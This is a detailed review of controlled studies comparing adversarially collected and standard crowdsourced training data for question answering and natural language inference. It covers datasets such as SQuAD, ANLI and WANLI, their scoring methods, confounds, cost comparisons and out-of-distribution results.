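# Adversarial versus standard crowdsourced training data: controlled comparisons of out-of-distribution generalization

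## The two ways of collecting data and what a fair comparison holds fixed

In adversarial data collection, paid online workers (crowdworkers) write training examples for language-processing systems while seeing a model's answers, and they earn a reward when the model is wrong. In standard data collection, workers write examples for the same task with no model present. Researchers can train a new model on each dataset and compare which does better on an out-of-distribution test set, meaning one that comes from a different source than the training data or was written using a different procedure.

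Most of the controlled comparisons date from 2019 to 2022 and used BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and similar models such as RoBERTa, which Facebook released in 2019. Current models are far stronger, so the absolute scores are outdated, though the differences between the two kinds of data may be less so.

### Two tasks and their scores

In extractive question answering, a system receives a passage and a question and marks the span of words in the passage that answers the question. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected more than 100,000 such questions on Wikipedia articles. For one passage about rain and snow, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity", and the answer to a question about where droplets collide with ice crystals is "within a cloud".

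Studies usually report two scores, exact match (EM) and F1. EM is the share of predictions identical to a reference answer. F1 measures word overlap, and for one question it equals 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of predicted words that occur in the reference and R is the share of reference words that occur in the prediction. Both scores ignore punctuation and articles, and when several people have supplied reference answers, the best match counts.

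Suppose a system marks "a cloud" where the reference is "within a cloud". Scoring ignores the article, so the prediction has one word and the reference two, giving P = 1, R = 1/2 and F1 = 0.67, while EM is 0. If a second annotator had marked "a cloud", the same prediction would score 1 on both EM and F1. Now suppose the system also answers "gravity" correctly and gets no credit on a third question. Over the three questions, EM is 33.3% and F1 is (1 + 0.67 + 0) / 3, or 55.6%. Human answers to SQuAD's test questions also scored lower on EM (77.0%) than on F1 (86.8%), mostly because annotators disagreed about inessential words. A difference of a few EM points between two models can therefore reflect where each model starts and ends its answers.

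In natural language inference (NLI), a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral), and is scored on accuracy. For example, given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" follows, "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts it, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might or might not be true. These sentences come from the worker instructions for SNLI, a large NLI dataset from 2015. Each worker received a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

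### Annotation artifacts

People who write hypotheses fall into habits, and some of these habits create annotation artifacts, which are patterns in the writing that predict the label without the task being done. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) looked for artifacts with a hypothesis-only test, in which they trained a simple text classifier to predict the label without the premise. Since the label describes a relation between the premise and the hypothesis, a classifier given only the hypothesis should do about as well as always guessing the most common label. On SNLI, that guess is right 34.3% of the time, but the classifier reached 67.0%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later dataset covering several genres, the classifier reached 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for guessing.

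The workers' habits show in the wording of their hypotheses. "Nobody", "no" and "never" point to contradiction, as does "sleeping", which contradicts nearly any activity in a caption. Neutral hypotheses are longer and add adjectives or a purpose. Entailed ones use generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors". The worked example in the SNLI instructions contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause, and Gururangan and colleagues thought it had probably primed the workers.

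A hypothesis-only test can show that a pattern exists in the data, but not that a full model relies on it. To test for reliance, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into an easy part, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly, and a hard part, which it had not. The best of three NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. This gap is consistent with the model relying on artifacts, though the hard part may also contain harder inferences. They also noted that the problem lies in the proportions of examples rather than in any single example. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would only make "no" a sign of the other two labels.

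Machine-written data has the same problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4 and two other language models. Hypothesis-only classifiers reached 86 to 96% accuracy on the hypotheses these models wrote, compared with 72% on human-written ones. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that negation words were still the leading cue for contradiction in a hypothesis-only model of SNLI.

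### The adversarial loop

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, collected a dataset known as ANLI by a procedure that later studies varied:

1. A worker receives a premise and a target label and writes a hypothesis meant to deserve that label.
2. The model in the loop, which is the model that workers try to fool, returns its probability for each label. If it favors the wrong one, the job is done. Otherwise the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.
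3. Two other people check a hypothesis that fooled the model, and a third breaks a tie. If the disagreement with the writer remains, the example goes.
4. The writer earns a bonus for each hypothesis that fooled the model and passed the check.

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) asked workers to write five questions per passage. They paid $0.75 for the five and another $0.15 for each question the model got wrong, so a worker could double the base pay. Because a model's answer can differ slightly from the worker's and still be right, they counted it as wrong only if its F1 against the worker's answer was below 40%, a threshold taken from *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020). If the worker marks "New York" and the model returns "New York City", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 80%, so the answer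 counts as correct. Several of these studies ran on Dynabench, a web platform for this kind of data collection that Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Dynabench*.

Collection can take several rounds. It is static if the same model stays in the loop throughout, and dynamic if researchers retrain the model after each round on the examples workers have written so far.

Researchers hope that a model's failures will expose its shortcuts and that training on those failures will remove the shortcuts. Suppose a model treats "not" as a sign of contradiction. Given the premise about the dogs, a worker writes "The dogs are not asleep", which follows from the premise, but the model answers "contradiction". Adding this example to the training set makes "not" a slightly weaker predictor of contradiction. Nie and colleagues make the general point that people can use a model's bias to fool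 it, and that the resulting examples are valuable for training until the bias is gone.

Adversarial collection can fail to improve generalization for several reasons. Workers who discover that the model is bad at arithmetic, for example, may keep writing about arithmetic because it pays. They may also replace one giveaway word with another. Correcting a model's reliance on a shortcut raises its score on another test only if the shortcut was lowering its score there. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams, et al., 2021) also raised the possibility that workers drift toward unnatural sentences or a narrow set of odd cases, which would make the data less diverse.

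### What else can differ between two datasets

Comparing an existing adversarial dataset with an existing standard one rarely isolates the effect of the model, because so much else changes with it.

A model's score depends heavily on the kind of passage it is tested on, so a fair comparison gives both groups of workers the same passages. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) repeated the SQuAD procedure on new kinds of text and tested more than 100 existing models. Average F1 fell by 3.8 points on newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews, while human scores fell by at most 3.0. Kaushik and colleagues also matched the number of questions for each passage. If two of five questions on a passage fooled the model, they drew two standard questions on that passage as well.

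A fair comparison also needs similar workers in each condition, because people who volunteer for a contest against a machine may write differently from people who fill in a form. Kaushik and colleagues assigned writers to conditions at random, as did Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) in *Models in the Loop*. Wallace and colleagues kept each worker to one condition and ran all conditions in parallel at the same time of day. Even after random assignment, the groups will differ again if frustrated workers leave one condition more often.

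Instructions and pay are hard to equalize. Standard collection can also ask for hard questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues encouraged workers to ask them in their own words, and disabled copying from the passage. Both randomized studies paid equal base rates, but only workers who faced a model could earn a bonus for fooling it. The studies therefore compare workers who had a model, feedback and a bonus with workers who had none of the three.

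The time workers spend also tends to differ. SQuAD's workers were told to spend four minutes on each paragraph and write up to five questions. In *Beat the AI*, where only questions that beat the model counted, a task of up to five questions took 9.2 to 12.0 minutes on average, depending on the model. The extra time may itself produce better questions.

Adversarial data needs especially careful verification, because a mislabeled example looks just like a model error, and rewarding writers for model errors encourages both. The model in the loop disagreed with the writer on 18.5% of ANLI examples, but verifiers confirmed a model error on only 9.5%. Verification also leaves the conditions with unequal numbers of examples. Wallace and colleagues had workers write 11,000 hypotheses in each of three conditions. After verification, 7,684 remained from the workers without a model, 7,102 from the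 static condition and 6,911 from the dynamic condition.

Finally, researchers choose which examples to keep. The fooling rate is the share of written examples that the model in the loop gets wrong. A fooled subset contains only those examples, whereas a random subset is drawn at random from everything written in the adversarial condition. A fooled subset therefore reflects both how people write when they are trying to fool a model and the removal of their failed attempts. Comparing a random subset with standard data leaves out the effect of that removal.

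### Three meanings of an equal budget

Even with all of that controlled, "the same budget" can mean the same number of examples, the same money or the same hours of work. The pay scheme of Kaushik and colleagues works out to $0.15 per question, plus $0.15 if it fools the model. *Models in the Loop*, by Bartolo and colleagues, reports median writing times of 57.2 seconds for a standard question and 61.5 for an adversarial one. At those rates and times, if 40% of adversarial questions fool the model, each costs $0.15 + 0.4 × $0.15 = $0.21, so a thousand cost $210 and take 61,500 seconds to write. The same money would buy 1,400 standard questions, but the same time would produce only about 1,075.

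To convert question counts into scores, suppose also that a model scores 60.0 on some test after training on 1,000 standard questions and 60.5 after training on 1,000 adversarial ones, and that each doubling of the standard data adds 2 points. These figures are invented.

| Held equal | Adversarial questions | Standard questions | Adversarial score | Standard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 60.5 | 60.0 |
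| Worker time | 1,000 | 1,075 | 60.5 | 60.2 |
| Money | 1,000 | 1,400 | 60.5 | 61.0 |

Adversarial data scores higher in the first two rows and lower in the third. Keeping only the questions that fooled the model takes even more time and money, because annotators must write 2,500 questions to keep 1,000. In the same time, standard collection yields 2,688 questions, which would score 62.9 by the same rule. For the same money, it yields 3,500, which would score 63.6. Each question that fooled the model would have to be much better than a standard one to make up the difference.

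Bartolo and colleagues found that standard collection took less time per question, but adversarial collection took less time per valid question that the model failed, at 4,863 seconds against 11,537. These figures exclude verification. Nie and colleagues conceded that standard data is probably cheaper if it isn't verified, but argued that it should be, and left a detailed comparison of cost and time to future work. Most of the experiments use equal numbers of examples, which is the right way to test whether one kind of example is more useful than the other but gives little guidance on which method a buyer should pay for.

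### Kinds of test set

People write adversarial test sets with a model in the loop. These test sets are out-of-distribution for standard training data, but much less so for adversarial training data, which people write by a similar procedure. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, also pointed out that selecting examples by a model's errors can remove those that test skills the task needs but the model already has.

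A gain on an adversarial test set need not carry over to an ordinary one, because the two contain different mixes of questions. Suppose the kinds of question that the model in the loop fails make up 10% of the ordinary test set and all of the adversarial one. If adversarial training data raises accuracy on those kinds by 10 points and lowers it on the rest by 2, accuracy rises by 10 points on the adversarial test set and falls by 0.8 points on the ordinary one (0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8).

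The choice of model in the loop can also distort the test. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four ordinary test sets with each of 18 models, removing the examples that simple classifiers built on that model could answer. Scores generally fell, and the ranking of the tested models changed with the filtering model. A tested model did especially badly when the same pretrained model had been used for filtering. The researchers also saw signs of this effect in ANLI and the *Beat the AI* data, which contain human-written examples, but two datasets were too few for a firm conclusion.

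Ordinary test sets, written with no model in the loop, can come from other datasets for the same task. They cover more of the task, but Miller and colleagues warned that such datasets differ in source text, procedure, interface and workers all at once, so it is hard to identify what caused a change in score. They also contain shortcuts. Proebsting and Poliak found that a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4, higher than on SNLI itself. Evidently, different datasets can contain the same artifacts, and when a test set shares artifacts with the standard training data, models trained on that data have an advantage that doesn't reflect better understanding.

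A third option is to have experts write the test. Wallace and colleagues had eight researchers write 1,000 NLI examples without a model in the loop, then dropped the 21 whose labels too few crowdworkers agreed with. Such a set avoids both crowdworkers' habits and the selection of examples that a model gets wrong. Bowman and Dahl see a weakness in this approach, which is that experts tend to write about the phenomena their field already studies.

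The earliest comparisons use adversarial and standard training sets of the same size, first in question answering, with increasingly strong models in the loop, and then in natural language inference (NLI). One later study randomly assigns question writers to conditions. Another collects NLI data over twenty rounds with no model, a static model or a dynamic one. A third gives workers a question generator.

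## Question answering datasets of equal size collected against weaker and stronger models

For *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues collected three adversarial datasets of equal size, each with a different model in the loop, and compared models trained on them with models trained on the same number of SQuAD questions. The weakest model in the loop was BiDAF, a 2017 system that predates large-scale pretraining on text. The other two were the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. All three were trained on SQuAD, where they scored 77.5, 90.3 and 93.6 F1 respectively. The study tests whether adversarial questions make better training data than standard ones, and whether using a stronger model in the loop makes them better still.

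### Collecting the questions

Workers wrote questions about SQuAD's Wikipedia passages, and each of the three datasets contains only the questions that its model in the loop answered incorrectly. Each dataset has 10,000 training, 1,000 validation and 1,000 test questions, and is named below after its model.

Bartolo and colleagues print some of the questions. In the RoBERTa set, one passage lists four football players with their season catches (77, 44, 39 and 31), and the question is "Who caught the second most passes?" In the BERT set, a worker asked "Where did almost half the people die?" about a passage in which plague killed about 7,000 of Newcastle's 20,000 inhabitants. The first question requires comparing numbers, which standard SQuAD questions rarely require. The second is hard partly because it is inaccurate, since 7,000 is closer to a third of 20,000.

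Workers fooled BiDAF on 59.4% of their attempts, BERT on 47.1% and RoBERTa on 44.0%. At those rates, 10,000 successful questions take about 16,800 attempts against BiDAF and 22,700 against RoBERTa. Workers earned $2 for a task of up to five successful questions. The project cost about $27,000 for 36,000 questions, or 75 cents each, including worker training and answer checking. For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues paid question writers $9 an hour, or 12 cents per question at the pace they suggested. That figure excludes checking and dates from 2016, but even so, the adversarial questions cost much more than an equal number of SQuAD questions.

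### The comparison at 10,000 questions

For the standard condition, Bartolo and colleagues took 10,000 SQuAD questions on the same passages as the adversarial questions. They trained BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa ten times on each of the four training sets, using a different random seed each time, and averaged the scores.

Bartolo and colleagues tested every model on SQuAD, on the three adversarial test sets and on parts of two other datasets. Natural Questions consists of real queries to Google's search engine, paired with Wikipedia pages that may answer them. For DROP (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019), crowdworkers wrote questions that require comparing, counting, sorting or arithmetic. From these two datasets, Bartolo and colleagues kept only the questions that a span of the passage can answer, which left 982 test questions from Natural Questions and 1,418 from DROP.

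The table gives F1. BERT's scores on the SQuAD test are within 0.6 points of RoBERTa's in every column, so the table omits them.

| Test set | Model trained | SQuAD (10,000) | BiDAF set | BERT set | RoBERTa set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | RoBERTa | 82.8 | 80.0 | 75.1 | 72.1 |
| Natural Questions | RoBERTa | 62.8 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 61.6 |
| Natural Questions | BERT | 68.2 | 69.8 | 65.7 | 62.4 |
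| DROP | RoBERTa | 39.4 | 55.4 | 52.6 | 51.2 |
| DROP | BERT | 28.9 | 50.6 | 47.6 | 47.4 |
| RoBERTa-adversarial | RoBERTa | 22.1 | 39.9 | 38.8 | 41.0 |
| RoBERTa-adversarial | BERT | 23.0 | 42.5 | 40.0 | 41.2 |

Adversarial training data nearly doubles the score on the test written against RoBERTa, but some of that gain comes from how the test was built. Every model in the loop had trained on SQuAD, so the adversarial tests contain only questions that a SQuAD-trained model got wrong. A new model trained on SQuAD will tend to miss many of the same questions, so the baseline score is low.

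The gain does not depend on training with questions written to fool the same model, though. RoBERTa scored 41.0 on this test after training on questions written to fool RoBERTa, and 39.9 after training on questions written to fool the much weaker BiDAF. The BiDAF set therefore gave 94% of the RoBERTa set's improvement over SQuAD. For BERT, the BiDAF set was the best of the four training sets on every test except SQuAD, including the test written against BERT (48.8, against 47.9 for the BERT set). These results fit better with the idea that all three adversarial sets teach some of the same skills, which SQuAD questions seldom require, than with the idea that adversarial data works mainly by correcting one model's particular mistakes. If it did, each model should have gained most from the questions that had fooled it.

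DROP is an independent dataset, but it belongs with the adversarial tests because Dua and colleagues also collected it with BiDAF in the loop. Workers could submit only questions that BiDAF got wrong. For example, BiDAF answered "Aragon" to the question "Where did Charles travel to first, Castile or Barcelona?" Dua and colleagues chose passages with many numbers, such as summaries of American football games. It is therefore unsurprising that all three adversarial sets help on DROP and that the BiDAF set helps BERT and RoBERTa most, by 21.7 and 16.0 points. (The introduction to *Beat the AI* gives more than 20 points for both, which does not match the paper's results table.) The BiDAF set also has more comparison questions than the other two.

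The third model, BiDAF, also improved on DROP, from 8.6 F1 when trained on SQuAD questions to 12.4, 14.5 and 22.9 when trained on the BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa sets. Training on these sets lowered its F1 on the SQuAD test from 54.3 to about 20, and its best gain on any of the three adversarial tests was 3.5 points. Training on the questions it had answered incorrectly lowered its score on the BiDAF test from 15.7 to 11.6. Outside DROP, only the two pretrained models gained much from the adversarial data.

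### SQuAD and Natural Questions

Training on each adversarial set gave worse results on the SQuAD test than training on standard data, and the loss grew with the strength of the model in the loop. RoBERTa scored 2.8 points lower when trained on the BiDAF set, 7.7 lower on the BERT set and 10.7 lower on the RoBERTa set. Bartolo and colleagues thought the 2.8-point loss was remarkably small, with some reason, because this test favors standard data. The same group of workers wrote SQuAD's training and test questions by the same procedure, so the test isn't out-of-distribution for a SQuAD-trained model.

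Natural Questions is therefore the only one of the six tests that is out of distribution for both kinds of training data and was collected without a model in the loop. Compared with standard data, adversarial data raised both RoBERTa's and BERT's scores on this test when it was collected against the weakest model, and lowered them when it was collected against the strongest. From weakest to strongest, the differences were +4.1, +0.8 and −1.2 points for RoBERTa and +1.6, −2.5 and −5.8 for BERT, an average of −0.5.

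I would not put much weight on the +4.1.

When trained on standard SQuAD questions, RoBERTa scored oddly low on this test, and its results were unstable. BERT scored 5.4 points higher after training on the same questions, and RoBERTa's ten runs had a standard deviation of 3.1 points, compared with 0.8 with the BiDAF set. BERT's gain of 1.6 points is small for a test of 982 questions, where an exact match score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Its exact match score rose by only 1.3 points. The 5.8-point loss with the RoBERTa set is harder to attribute to chance.

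### Adding adversarial questions to all of SQuAD

Few people would train a system only on questions that fooled another system. In a second experiment, Bartolo and colleagues trained on all 87,599 SQuAD training questions, with or without the adversarial sets. These are RoBERTa's F1 scores:

| Training data | SQuAD test | BiDAF test | BERT test | RoBERTa test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of SQuAD | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
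| SQuAD + BiDAF set | 86.7 | 69.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 |
| SQuAD + BERT set | 86.7 | 70.1 | 59.0 | 43.7 |
| SQuAD + RoBERTa set | 86.5 | 70.6 | 59.5 | 45.9 |
| SQuAD + all three sets | 86.9 | 74.1 | 65.1 | 52.7 |

The losses on SQuAD disappear, but the gains on the adversarial tests remain. BERT follows the same pattern, scoring between 86.9 and 87.2 on SQuAD throughout.

The sizes no longer match, since the combined sets have 10,000 or 30,000 extra questions and no condition adds the same number of standard ones. This difference in size matters little for the adversarial tests. Going from 10,000 SQuAD questions to 87,599 raised RoBERTa's score on the test collected against RoBERTa by 4.6 points, whereas adding 10,000 adversarial questions raised it by another 15.7 to 19.2. On the test collected against BiDAF, training on all of SQuAD gave the same score, 64.3, as training on only 10,000 questions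 from the BiDAF set.

*Beat the AI* does not report how the combined training sets do on Natural Questions or DROP, but a follow-up with the same data, *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), does. It tests RoBERTa on the twelve datasets of MRQA, a 2019 shared task on generalization in question answering. Adding all 30,000 adversarial questions to the SQuAD training data raised F1 from 58.5 to 68.7 on Natural Questions and from 52.7 to 68.4 on DROP, and left F1 on SQuAD itself almost unchanged (90.4 and 90.2). Average F1 rose from 60.9 to 64.2 on six of the datasets and from 59.7 to 64.3 on the other six. Natural Questions and DROP account for more than half of the total gain, and the remaining ten datasets gained about 2 points on average.

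This is the most favorable result for adversarial data on ordinary tests, but the training set was a third larger. Without a condition that adds 30,000 new standard questions, it is impossible to tell how much of the 2-point gain, or of the 10-point gain on Natural Questions, would have come from adding any new data.

### Why a stronger opponent cost more

Bartolo and colleagues offer two explanations for the growing performance losses on SQuAD and Natural Questions. Questions that fool a stronger model in the loop may differ more from ordinary questions. Alternatively, BERT and RoBERTa may be unable to learn well from questions designed to beat them, in which case a better model would learn more from the same data.

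Error rates on SQuAD's validation questions give the first explanation some support. BiDAF failed to match the reference answer exactly on 34.5% of them and RoBERTa on 13.1%, and some of those misses were only disagreements about where an answer begins or ends. A dataset of RoBERTa's failures therefore corresponds to a much smaller share of ordinary questions than a dataset of BiDAF's failures, and a model trained only on RoBERTa's failures sees few examples of the other ordinary questions.

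Results from the combined training sets suggest the same conclusion. When trained only on the RoBERTa set, RoBERTa did worse on the BiDAF and BERT tests than when trained only on the BiDAF set. But when each set was added to SQuAD's ordinary questions, the RoBERTa set helped most on all three adversarial tests. RoBERTa could evidently learn from the questions in the RoBERTa set, and Bartolo and colleagues suggest that it had overfitted to them when trained on them alone.

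Label noise may also contribute. Validators could answer slightly fewer of the questions written against stronger models, and the researchers removed unanswerable questions from the validation and test sets but not from the training sets. So the RoBERTa training set probably contains more bad examples than the BiDAF training set.

For someone buying 10,000 questions of training data, the results favor collecting them against the weakest model, BiDAF. The BiDAF set took the fewest attempts to collect, lowered SQuAD scores the least and gave the best scores on Natural Questions and DROP. If the buyer already has a large standard dataset, questions collected against the stronger models give slightly better scores on adversarial tests, by up to 3.5 points for RoBERTa.

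Tests written against a weaker model become outdated sooner. When trained on all the data combined, RoBERTa reached 74.1 on the BiDAF test, close to the 78.5 of a randomly chosen human validator, but only 52.7 on the RoBERTa test, where humans reached 73.7. Later studies have continued to use the sets as tests. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that models of up to 405 billion parameters still scored substantially lower on adversarial question answering tests, including one from Dynabench, than on ordinary ones. The first round of Dynabench's question answering data is identical to the *Beat the AI* sets, according to the dataset's Hugging Face page. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) included all three sets in a study of how real edits to Wikipedia passages affect models such as GPT-4o. These test scores do not show whether the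 transfer results hold for models of this size.

### Differences other than the model in the loop

Matching the passages and the number of questions removed two large confounds from the comparison with SQuAD, but the question writers still differed. SQuAD's workers wrote their questions in 2016 on another platform, years before the adversarial ones. Both projects required at least 1,000 completed tasks and a high approval rate, but Bartolo and colleagues screened their workers much more heavily. Of the 1,386 people who completed the training task, which included a practice round against BiDAF, 752 qualified, and the researchers later dismissed 99 and discarded all their work. Carefully selected and trained workers might have written more demanding questions even with no model present, and the design has no condition that would test this. It also lacks the random subset that Kaushik and colleagues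 later added in their randomized study.

The three adversarial sets were collected with the same instructions, pay and screening, so the trend with model strength is better supported than any single difference from SQuAD. However, the trend is based on three models, with one dataset for each.

The researchers tuned the models on validation questions from the same datasets they used for testing. They used SQuAD's validation questions for SQuAD, and a further 964 questions for Natural Questions and 1,409 for DROP. They did this for all four training sets, so it doesn't obviously favor one of them. But someone who trains a model for an unfamiliar source usually has no labeled questions from that source to tune on, and without them both the scores and the gaps between training sets could be different.

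## NLI training sets of equal size and their conflicting results

In natural language inference, the first two studies to compare adversarial and standard training data at equal size reached opposite conclusions. Nie and colleagues concluded that their adversarial dataset, ANLI, is more useful per example than the two large standard datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI). Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, concluded that ANLI is less useful than MNLI. The number of adversarial examples in each training set explains much of the disagreement.

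### What ANLI contains

Nie and colleagues collected ANLI in three rounds. In round 1, workers tried to fool a BERT model trained on SNLI and MNLI. In round 2, they tried to fool several RoBERTa models trained on the same data plus the round 1 examples and FEVER-NLI, a set of claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia. For round 3, the researchers added the round 2 examples to the training data and took passages from news, fiction, transcripts and how-to guides as well as Wikipedia. The three training sets have 16,946, 45,460 and 100,459 examples, or 162,865 in all.

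Most of ANLI's training examples never fooled a model. The training set includes workers' failed attempts, which were not verified, while the development and test sets contain only confirmed model errors. Confirmed errors make up 9.5% of ANLI's 169,265 examples, or about 16,100. Of those, 6,400 went into the development and test sets, which leaves about 9,700 for training, or 6% of the training set. ANLI's training data is therefore much closer to a random subset than to a fooled subset.

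In a side experiment, models trained on confirmed errors did much better than models trained on an equal number of unverified examples. In the later rounds, the models trained on unverified examples did no better than guessing.

### Replacing part of SNLI and MNLI with ANLI

For their main comparison, Nie and colleagues took a sample of SNLI and MNLI and added either 162,865 more examples from the same two datasets or all of ANLI. They then repeated the comparison at full size, training one RoBERTa model on all of SNLI and MNLI (about 942,000 examples) and another on the same number of examples, with ANLI replacing 162,865 of them (17% of the total). The table gives accuracy on the development sets. MNLI has two, one with the same genres as its training data and one with other genres.

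| Training data | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 | SNLI | MNLI (same / other genres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced size, standard only | 45.1 | 26.1 | 27.1 | 92.5 | 89.8 / 89.7 |
| Reduced size, with ANLI | 72.6 | 42.9 | 42.0 | 92.3 | 90.3 / 89.6 |
| Full size, standard only | 48.0 | 24.8 | 31.1 | 93.2 | 90.8 / 90.6 |
| Full size, with ANLI | 73.3 | 42.4 | 40.5 | 93.3 | 90.8 / 90.7 |

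The gains on ANLI are large, but the test favors the adversarial data for the same reason as in question answering. Models trained only on SNLI and MNLI scored below the 33% expected from guessing on the round 2 and 3 test sets, and training on ANLI raised those scores only to between 40 and 43%. A RoBERTa model trained on ANLI hypotheses without the passages did about as well (42.6% and 41.5%), so some of the gain may not come from better inference.

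These scores also date from 2019. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 10,000 SNLI examples and no ANLI examples. Both models scored between 55 and 73% on the three ANLI rounds, although the researchers note that such models may have already seen the test data. RoBERTa-large, trained on all of SNLI, scored 42.9, 29.4 and 28.3%.

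On SNLI and MNLI, three of the six differences are positive, two are negative and one is zero, and none exceeds half a point. These results are safer to read as no change than as the improvement Nie and colleagues describe, since an accuracy near 90% on MNLI's roughly 9,800 examples has a standard error of about 0.3 points. They are also weak evidence of how well ANLI substitutes for standard data. The standard examples that ANLI replaced added little on these tests, since going from the reduced standard set to the full one raised scores by only 0.7 points on SNLI and about 1 point on MNLI.

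Nie and colleagues also reported gains on stress tests, sets of constructed examples that each target one weakness. Accuracy on numerical reasoning rose from 62.1% to 80.6% when they added ANLI to SNLI, MNLI and FEVER-NLI. The training set with ANLI was about 14% larger, so the comparison was not size-matched. Another 14% of the same standard data would hardly have produced an 18-point gain, but standard data about different passages might have. Numbers appear in 72 to 73% of the passages in ANLI's first two rounds, compared with 10% of SNLI's premises and 16% of MNLI's, so ordinary hypotheses about the ANLI passages would also have involved dates and ages.

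Scores on the other stress tests changed less. They rose by 4 to 5 points on antonyms and by at most 0.3 points on negation, and fell by about half a point on word overlap. Nie and colleagues nevertheless list negation and word overlap among the tests for which ANLI seems particularly useful.

### A replacement test on other datasets

A later experiment used a wider range of ordinary test sets. In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI's 393,000 examples, and separately on a set of the same size in which ANLI replaced a random 41% of MNLI. They repeated the comparison with FEVER-NLI and with their own dataset, WANLI, in place of ANLI.

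To build WANLI, researchers selected MNLI examples on which a RoBERTa model's predictions had fluctuated during training, and used GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, to write similar ones. Crowdworkers then labeled the new examples and revised a few. A model guided the selection, but nobody tried to write examples that would fool it.

The table gives accuracy. FEVER-NLI has no score on its own test because that test isn't out-of-distribution for it.

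| Test set | MNLI only | Part ANLI | Part FEVER-NLI | Part WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE diagnostic (expert-written) | 68.5 | 67.8 | 66.8 | 71.0 |
| HANS (misleading word overlap) | 78.1 | 79.9 | 76.5 | 83.1 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 52.7 | 68.7 | 56.7 | 77.0 |
| Winograd NLI (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 56.1 | 60.5 | 57.1 | 61.9 |
| Natural Questions NLI | 62.3 | 62.5 | 61.8 | 62.9 |
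| FEVER-NLI | 68.3 | 72.3 | – | 71.1 |
| BIG-Bench NLI (four small tasks) | 64.7 | 72.3 | 58.4 | 76.2 |

Replacing part of MNLI with ANLI raised accuracy on six of the seven tests and the average from 64.4% to 69.1%. Accuracy fell only on the GLUE diagnostic set, by an amount well within chance for 1,104 examples. This is the best evidence from these early NLI comparisons that ANLI helps on tests that were not written to fool a model. Variety alone does not explain the gain, because FEVER-NLI also added new Wikipedia text but lowered scores on four of the six remaining tests.

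But more than two thirds of the total gain comes from QNLI and BIG-Bench. Both have only two labels, entailment or not, so a model can score higher just by answering "entailment" more or less often. The model trained on MNLI alone scored close to chance on QNLI, whose hypotheses are questions rather than statements, so some of the 16-point gain may come from adapting to the unusual format. The results also depended on how ANLI was combined with MNLI. When Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues added ANLI to all of MNLI instead of replacing part of it, accuracy reached only 62.4% on QNLI and was 77.9% on HANS, the latter slightly lower than with MNLI alone.

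WANLI gave higher scores than ANLI on every test except FEVER-NLI, with 103,000 new examples to ANLI's 163,000. Evidently, researchers can do better than ANLI on most of these tests without asking anyone to fool a model.

### Training on ANLI alone

Other studies trained models on either ANLI or MNLI alone. MNLI is 2.4 times as large, so these comparisons are not matched for size, but they suggest that the value of ANLI depends on the model being trained.

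In *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) trained three sizes of Google's T5 model and tested them on eleven datasets for judging whether a text is factually consistent with its source. Their score is the probability, in percent, that a model ranks a randomly chosen consistent text above a randomly chosen inconsistent one, so guessing gives 50.

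| T5 model | Trained on MNLI | Trained on ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| Small (60 million parameters) | 63.5 | 51.8 |
| Large (770 million) | 77.8 | 81.5 |
| XXL (11 billion) | 82.8 | 83.0 |

The small model learned almost nothing useful from ANLI. The large model did better with ANLI than with MNLI, although ANLI has fewer than half as many examples. The XXL model's averages were nearly equal for the two training sets, but ANLI gave better results on three of the five summarization datasets and worse results on all three dialogue datasets.

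RoBERTa's scores on HANS show a similar reversal. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), RoBERTa-base scored 57.9% after training on ANLI and 72.0% after training on MNLI. With RoBERTa-large, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues got 80.6% from ANLI and 78.1% from MNLI. The comparison is rough because the two studies trained their models separately, but it matches BiDAF's small gains in question answering.

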